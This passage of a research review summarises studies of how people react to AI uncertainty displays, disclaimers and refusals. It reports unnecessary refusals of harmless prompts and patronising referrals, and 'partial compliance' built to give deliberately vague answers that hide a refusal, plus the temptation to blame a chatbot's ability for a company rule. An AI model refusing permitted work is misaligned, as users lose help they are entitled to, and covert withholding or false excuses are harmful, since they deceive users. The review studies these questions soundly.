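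Users usually trust an AI model less when it says "I'm not sure" about a factual question. A milder expression of doubt may increase their trust, at least where certainty would be hard to believe.

Moderate expressions of uncertainty also raised trust when the AI model was inaccurate, so a designer could use them to gain trust without improving the model's suggestions. Participants commented that the same level of doubt came across differently depending on the model's accuracy, a difference the ratings did not fully capture. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, but advise designers to put accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks or weak models.

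### Do displays of uncertainty make people check?

A hedge may prompt people to check an answer, as a human adviser's doubt did in Sah and colleagues' study. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, participants said they searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. But they did not click links in the hedged answers more often than links in the unhedged ones.

In a quiz experiment with only six participants, each person saw answers with and without hedges, and with citations that either did or did not match the answer. Hedges led people to check citations more often. They also made people less likely to adopt answers with mismatched citations, but had little effect on whether they adopted answers with matching ones. This pattern is consistent with appropriate reliance, but with so few participants it only shows that the effect is worth testing in a larger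 study.

More detailed displays may not have the same benefit. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of showing where in an answer the uncertainty lies. They recruited 192 people in the United States, most of them graduates, and gave them eight medical questions of the kind that Kim and colleagues had used. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw the same answers with one of three displays:

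- The output-level display was a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. The percentage was the model's own estimate.
- The relation-level display was a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it. Each of them had its own percentage, which started from the model's own estimate.
- The token-level display coloured individual words, with a darker red for those to which the model had assigned a lower probability as it wrote. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A word with a probability of 0.9 counted as 10% uncertain.

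The page also had links and a search panel, and the researchers recorded whether participants used them.

Colouring individual words made people agree with the AI model more often, on 73% of questions compared with 67% in the group that saw no display. Agreement was higher for both right answers (89% against 83%) and wrong ones (57% against 52%), so the colours did not help people tell them apart. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking a few words in red may reassure people about the rest.

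That reassurance may be false, because a word's probability isn't the probability that a claim is true. In the pharmacy example, a model might have given "strain" and "harm" similar probabilities before "the kidneys". The display would then mark "strain" in red, although either word would be acceptable. If the model had learned a common medical error, it might give every word in the sentence a high probability, and the display would mark nothing.

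People who saw the diagram checked the AI model's answers less than people who saw no display, though they agreed with it about as often. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had relied on the AI model's answer (74% against 68%), but they were less confident in their own final answers (3.96 against 4.25 out of 5).

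The single percentage also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but it did not significantly change their agreement or checking. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

### When the display replaces the check

The diagram may have reduced checking because it looked like the result of a check. A person who looks up a medical claim wants to learn what supports it, what counts against it and how strong each point is. The diagram showed all of that on the same screen. Villavicencio and colleagues call this "internal verification", and think it replaced outside sources. Of the 21 people who were shown a display and said they had not verified answers, 12 had seen the diagram. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information.

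But the same model produced the answer, the arguments and the initial percentages. If it had the wrong dose for a drug, it could also argue for that dose and report high confidence in its arguments. A drug leaflet could expose the mistake because someone else wrote the leaflet. The danger is greatest when the uncertainty estimates are poor. The researchers did not select answers by how good these estimates were, because they wanted a realistic test of what current models provide.

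One result complicates this explanation. People who saw the diagram searched the web for 34% of the questions that the AI model got wrong, but for only 16% of those it got right. The drop in searching was therefore mostly on questions the model got right, so the diagram may have helped people decide what to check. But they accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no display. The questions were hard, and searching did not always settle them. One participant who reported checking carefully and being very confident got half of the answers wrong.

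The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail because the bar, diagram and coloured text look very different and the numbers behind them came from different methods. It does show that adding information about uncertainty can increase acceptance or reduce checking, so designers need to test a display before assuming it makes people more careful.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested simpler displays on a much larger sample. Each of 5,151 adults in the United States saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence rating, icons for its sources, icons plus wording that sounded more or less sure, or nothing extra. Some answers were right and others wrong, and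 the researchers attached high and low confidence to both.

Participants scored the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Scores averaged 3.77 when the answer came with a high confidence rating and 3.62 when it came with a low one. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was about equally small, so the confidence rating influenced people about as much as whether the answer was correct, even though the rating was uninformative.

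Once the next screen told participants whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen some expression of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The loss was greatest when the chatbot had been confident and wrong, which matches what MacCoun and colleagues found with courtroom witnesses. In ordinary use, people aren't told right away whether an answer is correct, so they may have only their first impression to go on.

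Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people who regularly use AI tools. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. For that person, a confidence rating would work like the diagram and replace an outside check.

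Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. But in the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust of all the displays. People may want a number but still be put off when it is 30%, or even 85%.

A model may also use phrases such as "probably" differently from people. Belem, Kelly and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, cite earlier evidence that people, as a population, broadly agree on the probabilities such phrases express. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier research. They then asked GPT-4o science questions, prompted it to express its uncertainty in words, and calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether its answers were right.

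| Phrase | Probability that people understand | Value that best fitted GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The confidence people read into "sure" was close to GPT-4o's accuracy when it used the word, but the two were far apart for "very likely". Readers would find "very likely" reassuring, although on these questions it was closer to a sign that the answer might be wrong. They would also see little difference between "almost certain" and "very likely", even though GPT-4o was much more accurate when it said "almost certain".

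The exact values should be read with caution. They describe how the phrases related to right answers on one set of questions, and Duan and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o what it meant by them. Some unrelated phrases, such as "can" and "very likely", received the same value, which suggests the estimates are coarse. The zero for "likely" may rest on only a few answers. The broader point is better supported, because for several models the fitted values predicted errors better than the human ones did.

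### What makes a hedge useful

Hedges are most useful when they track the system's errors. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the cases from their second experiment in which the two already matched, such as an unsure explanation for an answer the model had given a low probability. In those cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation on existing data, so nobody had used a system that hedged this way or learned over time that its hedges were reliable.

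Better judgement of the answers still did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice part, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not have a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy. For someone with a question about medicines, a hedge is more useful if it comes with a leaflet or a pharmacist's phone number.

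The hedge should also apply to something the user can look up. "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril leaves the user to guess which part is in doubt. "Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, but I'm not sure whether a single dose matters" gives the user a specific question to ask. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly suggested that the chatbot highlight the parts of an answer that need fact-checking. The experiment with coloured words shows that marking the exact place in the text isn't enough. The mark has to be on a claim, because nobody can look up whether "strain" was the right word.

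Finally, people have to understand the hedge as the designer intended. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a confidence score represents and how the system arrived at it. An operator could say, "Of the answers we rate at 70%, about seven in ten are right," which would rule out most of the other meanings their interviewees gave, and could add that nobody has checked this particular answer. Verbal hedges need the same care because people will give the words their everyday meaning. If a model says "very likely" mostly when it is wrong, an engineer with access to its past answers can use the phrase to detect errors, but a customer who reads it as 85% will trust the answer and take the ibuprofen.

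## Do general disclaimers change how much people believe?

In most experiments, general disclaimers have barely changed how people rate a chatbot or its answers, and the evidence that they change behaviour is tentative. A disclaimer could make people more cautious in general, but it can't show them which answers are doubtful, as a hedge can, because it applies to every answer.

In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. Everyone read the same factually correct answers, then rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and the credibility of the information.

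The warning had no significant effect on trustworthiness (f = .07) or credibility (f = .06). With two equal groups, f is half the difference between their averages in standard deviations, so people who read the warning gave ratings about an eighth of a standard deviation lower. They also rated the chatbot as slightly less objective (f = .10). This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had decided in advance to disregard effects below .15. They had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

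The rating scales could detect larger differences. In a second experiment, 1,059 people rated the trustworthiness of the same information at 5.64 out of 7 when it came from a human scientist and 5.11 when it came from ChatAI. In the experiment with the warning, people's existing attitudes towards chatbots were also much more strongly related to trustworthiness (f = .55) than the warning was.

Fifty-five percent of participants failed a check on whether they had received information about the chatbot's data sources. Excluding them changed the results little. This is some evidence against the idea that the warning would have worked if people had noticed it, but it isn't decisive because only about 230 people remained in the sample.

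### Warnings that people read beforehand

Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, a study with 594 people. Warnings about the system's limitations didn't change participants' trust, but an authoritative style raised it. This may be because people read a warning once but encounter the style in every sentence of the answer.

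In *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, Henestrosa (2025) reports three experiments conducted with Joachim Kimmerle. Participants read an introduction to AI text generation, then one or two science articles that they believed an AI system had written, alone or with a human. Some introductions only explained the technology, while others also described its strengths or limitations.

The first experiment, with 341 people, took place in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. People who had read about the limitations and people who had read about the strengths found the articles about equally credible. The tone of the articles mattered far more. Each participant read a neutral article on climate change and another that used words such as "terrifying" and "shocking", and the neutral one scored almost a point higher for credibility on a seven-point scale.

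In the second experiment, 409 people in the United States read an article about fat-shaming. Reading about AI's limitations made the author seem less credible if the article named an AI system as its only author (p = .038), but not if it said that a human had checked and revised the text. Readers may have assumed that the human would catch the errors. But the groups were uneven because many people in the joint-authorship group misremembered who had written the article, and Henestrosa excluded them.

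*Always Check Important Information!*, a journal article on three experiments, reports that across all three, the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text and only minor effects on how they perceived its author. The third experiment had a less expected result, relevant to whether disclaimers look honest.

A demonstration might seem more convincing than a written warning. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Beforehand, one group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same patch of skin. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, and one group saw none.

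The introductions had no significant effect on trust in the system as a whole after the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as a general tendency to trust AI. People who saw the demonstration rated individual predictions differently from people who saw no examples, but the differences were small and inconsistent.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of predictions, which had different mixes of right and wrong ones. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in trust in individual predictions, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. For the gap between people's trust and the system's actual performance, the figures were 30.6% and 3.2%. Part of that larger difference arises because the measure includes performance, which itself varied from set to set.

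Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

### What people do after seeing a disclaimer

A disclaimer could affect what people do without affecting their ratings. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this with 400 people in the United States in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. The advice on the LSAT questions was right about half the time.

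In one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know everything about the person's situation. The figures below cover LSAT questions where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Switched to the advice when it was wrong | 56% | 44% |
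| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. The disclaimer therefore seems to have made their reliance more appropriate (p = .04). Two more elaborate methods, colouring uncertain words and hinting at the answer without stating it, did not significantly improve the ratio.

The result (p = .04) could easily be chance, because Bo and colleagues compared three interventions on several measures. Participants who saw the disclaimer also did not get significantly more answers right. When estimating the contents of the jars, they moved less towards the advice (p = .03), but they were not significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

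People who saw the disclaimer found the advice less helpful, but they did not rate it as significantly less accurate.

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested a similar warning in a Canadian university course on databases in 2024. For bonus marks, 199 students completed an assignment with access to a GPT-4 tutor. They answered the first question on their own and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor's replies included a warning about its limitations and advice to check its answers.

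The tutor often explained this question poorly. After using it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = .06). They also changed slightly fewer answers (1.04 against 1.26, p = .19). Trust ratings did not differ significantly.

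The researchers conclude that disclaimers improved students' performance, but these p-values don't justify so strong a claim. The difference in message length was clearer, with students who saw the disclaimer averaging 26 words per message and the others 22 (p = .03). Wariness of the tutor may have led them to give it more detail, but longer messages are weak evidence that they checked its answers.

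The two experiments give some reason to think that a disclaimer can make people follow bad advice less often. Both used a warning inside the reply that told people to check, whereas the German warning came before the conversation and described the chatbot's data. The different results could therefore be due to the wording or position of the warning, and not only to the difference between ratings and behaviour.

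### Does a disclaimer make a system look honest?

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that a disclaimer can backfire because admitting a limit makes the system seem honest. Todkar bases this on an exploratory study in which 52 participants rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold text at the end, or a banner at the top.

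The claim rests on participants' open comments. One wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Of the 378 sets of ratings, 99 were for paragraphs without a disclaimer, so the study could have compared trust with and without one, but Todkar does not report that comparison. The high average trust rating (3.94 out of 5) doesn't support the claim, because it could have been just as high without any disclaimers.

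The study's measure of the disclaimers' influence also has a problem. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (no influence) to 5 (very strong influence). The average was 3.12 for paragraphs without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for paragraphs with one, depending on the disclaimer's format. Participants saw about ten paragraphs each, so some may have been thinking of an earlier disclaimer. Others may have chosen the middle of the scale because the question made no sense for a paragraph without a disclaimer. In either case, the ratings are weak evidence of what a particular disclaimer did.

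The disclaimer in the AI category described the paragraph as general information about AI systems that might be inaccurate or incomplete. A reader could take this as a note on an article about AI, rather than as an AI system admitting its own weaknesses.

Henestrosa's third experiment is a better test. In August 2024, 512 German-speaking adults saw one of four introductions, or none, and then read an article by GPT-4 about social media and mental health. Afterward, they rated the credibility of the article's author from 1 to 7.

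| Introduction | AI as author | Human author with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 5.06 |
| Basic explanation | 5.15 | 5.67 |
| Explanation and strengths | 5.54 | 5.73 |
| Explanation and limitations | 5.66 | 5.59 |
| Explanation, strengths and limitations | 5.24 | 5.47 |

Honesty about limitations does not explain the pattern in author credibility well. Credibility was significantly higher after the text about limitations (p = .010), which fits that explanation, but it was also higher after the text about strengths (p = .042), which mentioned no limitations. When the author was an AI, average credibility after the text covering both was almost the same as with no introduction, even though that text included limitations.

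Henestrosa suggests instead that any information about an unfamiliar technology may make it seem more credible, even information about its weaknesses. In an earlier study that supports this, Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people trusted and relied on a decision aid more after learning why it might make errors, even when the aid did not deserve that trust. Such an explanation tells people something about how the system works, unlike a line that only says it can make mistakes.

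The increase in Henestrosa's experiment was small, and readers did not find the article more credible. In the second experiment, information about limitations made an AI author seem less credible. Some people read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, as Todkar's participant did, but there is no good evidence yet that this raises trust on average.

### Why disclaimers might have little effect

The simplest explanation is that people don't notice disclaimers or soon forget them. In Henestrosa's first experiment, 284 of 657 people could not correctly say how the introduction had presented AI. Some had read the basic explanation and thought it emphasised AI's strengths. Henestrosa excluded all 284, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than ordinary readers. The type of disclaimer still made little difference to them, which suggests inattention is only part of the explanation.

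People may also stop responding to a warning because they have seen it so often. This habituation seems likely when a disclaimer stays on the screen through every conversation. Bo and colleagues, who call it alarm fatigue, doubt that the effect of their own disclaimer would last. They suggest varying the wording or showing the warning only when errors are especially likely.

Direct evidence of habituation to AI disclaimers is scarce. Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard notice, because participants rated the influence of banners above AI paragraphs at 3.11, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. That difference could easily be chance. In Henestrosa's third experiment, only 31% of participants had ever used a large language model, so most had had little chance to get used to chatbot disclaimers, though they may have learned to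 ignore fine print elsewhere. Each of these experiments took place in a single session or assignment, and a proper test would follow the same users for weeks.

A disclaimer may also be too general to affect belief in any one answer. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot is right 80% of the time and puts a disclaimer under every answer. An answer with the disclaimer still has an 80% chance of being right. If the chatbot instead hedged on 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a hedged answer would have a 40% chance of being right and an unhedged one a 90% chance. Customers could use that difference to decide which answers to check. A disclaimer on every answer should lower trust only among customers who had expected the chatbot to be right more than 80% of the time, and they can't learn from it how much to lower their trust.

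Specific warnings may work better than general ones, as Clayton and colleagues found in 2020 for warnings about misinformation. Zhou and colleagues found that structured risk information did at least lower trust in language models.

Finally, many people may already know what the disclaimer says. The database students began with little faith in chatbots, giving an average of 3.15 out of 7 to a statement that they trusted chatbots' responses to be accurate and reliable. They would have learned nothing new from a warning that chatbots make mistakes. Even so, they became more confident after using a tutor that, on average, lowered their marks. Knowing that chatbots could be wrong did not help them recognise when this one was.

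These explanations call for different remedies. Larger type might help people who overlook a disclaimer, but not those who already agree with it. If the main problem is that the warning is too general, the operator has to find out which answers are likely to be wrong, which is much harder than moving the disclaimer.

### How often do chatbots give medical disclaimers?

AI models have largely stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers to health questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), a study led by Sonali Sharma, found that the share of models' answers to 500 medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025) reports that the study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and xAI.

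A different count seems to contradict this. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, analysed 908 answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 gave in July 2025 to real patients' questions. In 97% of the answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. According to eMarketer, Sharma's team counted statements that the model was not qualified to give medical guidance, but not simple advice to see a doctor. Reis put disclaimers and referrals on a single five-point scale and recorded only the strongest statement in each answer. An answer that said both "I am not a doctor" and "make an appointment" would count as a referral, so the 97% figure does not measure how many answers admitted a limit.

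The questions differed too. Reis selected messages from people who described undiagnosed symptoms and wanted advice, so a referral was often the obvious reply. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample of the answers ranged from moderate to substantial.

Unlike a fixed disclaimer, a referral can also reflect the patient's situation. All four models gave stronger referrals when the patient's problem was more urgent, so patients got some indication of urgency from the wording, but not of whether the rest of the answer was right.

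Neither count fully describes what users see, because Reis collected the answers through the companies' programming interfaces, which leave out any notice that a product displays on the screen. In January 2026, ChatGPT still displayed a line saying that it could make mistakes. There are no comparable counts for models released in 2026. There is also no direct evidence on whether people believed medical answers more after the disclaimers disappeared. The experiments suggest that people's ratings would hardly have changed, but some users may have lost a reminder to check the answers.

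## How do people judge an AI model that refuses a request?

People usually rate a refusal well below an answer, especially when the refusal is short and unexplained. They object least when the model withholds help without saying so. Most of the research measures satisfaction or preference, and either can fall while trust stays the same.

### Styles of refusal

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies: a brief denial with no reason, and factual, opinionated and diverting denials. In one study the model lacked the technical ability to do what the user asked, and in the other a policy restricted its answer. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

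Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added partial compliance. They compared five responses:

- A direct refusal declines without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal declines and gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives only general information, with no sign of a refusal.
- Full compliance answers the question completely.

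The researchers had GPT-4o write all five responses to each question in advance. They told it to make the partly compliant ones "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete".

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each asked four chatbots two harmless-sounding questions apiece, such as how vaccines work or how to check someone's academic achievements. Before each question, participants read a motive to adopt. For the vaccine question, some pretended to be medical students working on an assignment, while others pretended to be writing a speech that falsely called vaccines ineffective and harmful.

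For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives and withheld help from those with harmful ones. For the rest, they did the reverse. Each participant saw four full answers and one example of each way of withholding help, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how far each response fell short of a full answer, in points on a seven-point scale. For frustration, a higher number is worse.

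| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

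On every measure, people rated every way of withholding help lower than a full answer, but partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Giving a reason raised ratings of transparency and ethical appropriateness the most, but did little to make a refusal seem helpful.

The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the motive they were assigned explained less than 0.1%. People preferred a full answer even when they were pretending to want it for something harmful.

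Because of the questions it used, the study probably overstates how much people dislike refusals. Few people would see any danger in explaining how vaccines work or listing the benefits of a balanced diet, so a chatbot that refuses looks broken. The chatbots also could not know a user's motive, and the researchers could not confirm that participants kept to their roles. The results are therefore better evidence about unnecessary refusals than about refusals of requests most people would find dangerous.

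The best predictor of the ratings was how well a response matched what participants expected the chatbot to share. But participants reported the match and their satisfaction on the same form, straight after seeing the response, so someone annoyed by a refusal might have marked both down. The correlation therefore doesn't show that operators could make refusals more acceptable by changing users' expectations, for example by explaining the rules in advance.

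### What people choose when they can compare

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, unlike participants in an experiment, who have no real need for the answer. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single prompt.

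Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a program, which was 88% accurate in a test, to sort the rest. The program separated refusals on ethical grounds, which include most policy refusals, from refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices. It also identified responses that mentioned an ethical or technical limit and then attempted the task anyway. Pasch calls these responses "disclaimers", though each applies to only one answer.

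| Response | Won the vote | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical concern, then an attempt | 38% | 27% |
| Technical limit, then an attempt | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

The rates for normal answers are below 50% because about a third of votes were ties. After controlling for the competing models and some features of the responses, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal lowered it by 21. Mentioning an ethical concern and then helping lowered it by only 7 points. Users seem to object much more to getting no help than to hearing about a limit.

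The topic made some difference. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as potentially harmful and 7% when it had not. They won about 15% on prompts about illegal activity but only 5% on prompts about violence, though some of these categories contained few cases. About 70% of ethical refusals followed prompts that the tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals may have been unnecessary, which would help explain why voters disliked them.

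Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher chance of winning, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt's topic went with a 1.6-point higher chance. For technical refusals, matching the topic helped slightly, but length made no reliable difference. Longer refusals may do better because they have room for reasons and alternatives, but Pasch measured only length and similarity to the prompt. Models may also write longer refusals to questions where users find a refusal easier to accept.

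Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem patronising or judgemental. Another explanation is that the other model's answer is more useful when the refusal is ethical. If one model won't write an offensive joke, the other may supply exactly what the user wanted, whereas if one can't look up today's gold price, the other probably can't either, and any figure it gives may be invented. Voters could therefore prefer the competitor more often after an ethical refusal without feeling judged.

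A vote also can't show whether someone trusts a model, because a person may prefer one of the two answers without believing it. A user might vote for an explanation of a drug interaction over a referral to a pharmacist, yet trust the next answer more from the chatbot that made the referral. A vote on one prompt would miss that later trust, but a 599-person experiment has tested how refusals affect belief in a model's other answers.

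Votes do help predict which models people turn to. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used data from the same site, now called LMArena. It jointly modelled whether people make a safe or risky request and which model's response they prefer, given that some models would refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but they also refused more often. Their refusals allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests.

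Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could further concentrate the market in favour of proprietary models. For an operator, the finding means a refusal may send users to a less restrictive system without changing their opinion of which system is more reliable. They may even trust the substitute less but rely on it more because it answers their requests.

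### How a refusal can imply blame

A refusal can offend the person who asked by what it implies about them. Li and colleagues classified 3,200 responses from 16 models to 200 harmful requests, sorting the refusals by the reason they gave. About 77% of the responses were refusals. Of these, 70% cited ethics, harm or law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability.

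Most of the refusals cited moral reasons, which isn't surprising because the requests were harmful. But models sometimes mistake a harmless request for a harmful one, and the person who made it may then get the same moral rebuke.

Models also apologise less than they used to when they refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. No model softened its refusals with hedges. Models more often tried to make up for refusing, with 55% of refusals offering help with something else and 39% including some alternative help.

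An apology may do little to remove the sense of blame. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) studied the language chatbots use to refuse unsafe requests and found that refusals tended to raise the stakes of the exchange "despite their contrite openings". Expressions of concern can also come across as blame. Li and colleagues found that some responses to violent or sexual requests suggested the user might need mental health treatment, which a user could easily take as an accusation.

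Refusals were most sympathetic when the request was about suicide or self-harm, but about 40% of those refusals still described the request or its intent as wrong. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance to be non-judgemental. They did not test how users reacted to the refusals.

### Refusals in longer relationships

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how users react to refusals. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. The study can't show how common any reaction is, but it covers what happens before and after a refusal, which the experiments leave out.

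Some users already thought of a chatbot as a friend when it first refused them. One said they became angry and sad when ChatGPT would not continue, as though they were losing a friend. They later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend professional help and wished they had listened sooner. A rating taken straight after the refusal would have missed this change of mind.

The survey had similar results. Participants read descriptions of refusals and rated the refusals' likely effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. Participants were mostly predicting other people's experiences, and the researchers drew the descriptions from news reports and Reddit discussions, where complaints are more common than praise.

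A refusal can also change how a user interprets the rest of the conversation. One user had been chatting with a model about how alcohol affects people as they age when it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and suggested a doctor. The user already knew they could ask a doctor and felt patronised. The reply may have been meant to protect the user, but it raised doubts about privacy. The system no longer seemed to be on their side, so they wondered what it might do with the information.

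People welcomed referrals more when they could act on them. The user who came to appreciate ChatGPT's advice lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another was reluctant to call a crisis line because it might lead to a police visit. Professionals generally supported referrals, but recognised that a distressed person might take one as rejection. A study that asks people to rate a referral they will never need can't measure how much a referral's value depends on the help available nearby.

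Several users felt ashamed or accused when a model refused. One preferred the companion chatbot Replika's reply, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it attributed the limitation to the system. This fits Pasch's finding that voters penalise technical refusals less than ethical ones. Operators may therefore be tempted to blame the chatbot's ability when a company rule prevents it from answering, which is kinder to the user but untrue.

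If the pharmacy's chatbot says it is still learning about medicines, the customer may think the pharmacy lacks reliable information, or try again next month. "The pharmacy doesn't let me advise on combining medicines" is accurate and doesn't blame the customer either. Models seldom gave this kind of reason in Li and colleagues' sample.

Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people came to depend on them. Professionals compared this to a therapist telling a new patient when the law requires breaking confidentiality. People who know in advance what a chatbot will do in a particular situation are less likely to feel betrayed if it later refuses a request.

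### The best-liked way to withhold help

Partial compliance avoids offending users by hiding the refusal. Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked people how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose, partial compliance did not score lower than an explained refusal. Partial compliance scored 0.94 points below a full answer, and an explained refusal scored 1.10 points below.

That difference is too small to show that people found partial compliance more transparent. But in an explained refusal, the chatbot states that it is withholding something and why, while Zheng and colleagues designed partial compliance to create "an illusion of compliance". If the ratings reflected actual openness, the explained refusal should have scored much higher.

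People with a harmless motive rated partial compliance about 0.55 points higher for transparency than an explained refusal. People with a harmful motive rated it about 0.22 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Those with a harmless motive may have had less reason to suspect that the chatbot was holding back, which would make partial compliance more likely to mislead them.

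Participants noticed that partial compliance gave them less complete answers. When rating how far the chatbot had done what they asked, they scored partial compliance 1.34 points below a full answer and a direct refusal 4.18 points below. But someone who finds an answer vague may conclude that the chatbot knows little about the subject, or that there is little to know, and so have no reason to look for the missing part. Participants also never had to use the answers, so they had no opportunity to discover what was missing and change their ratings.

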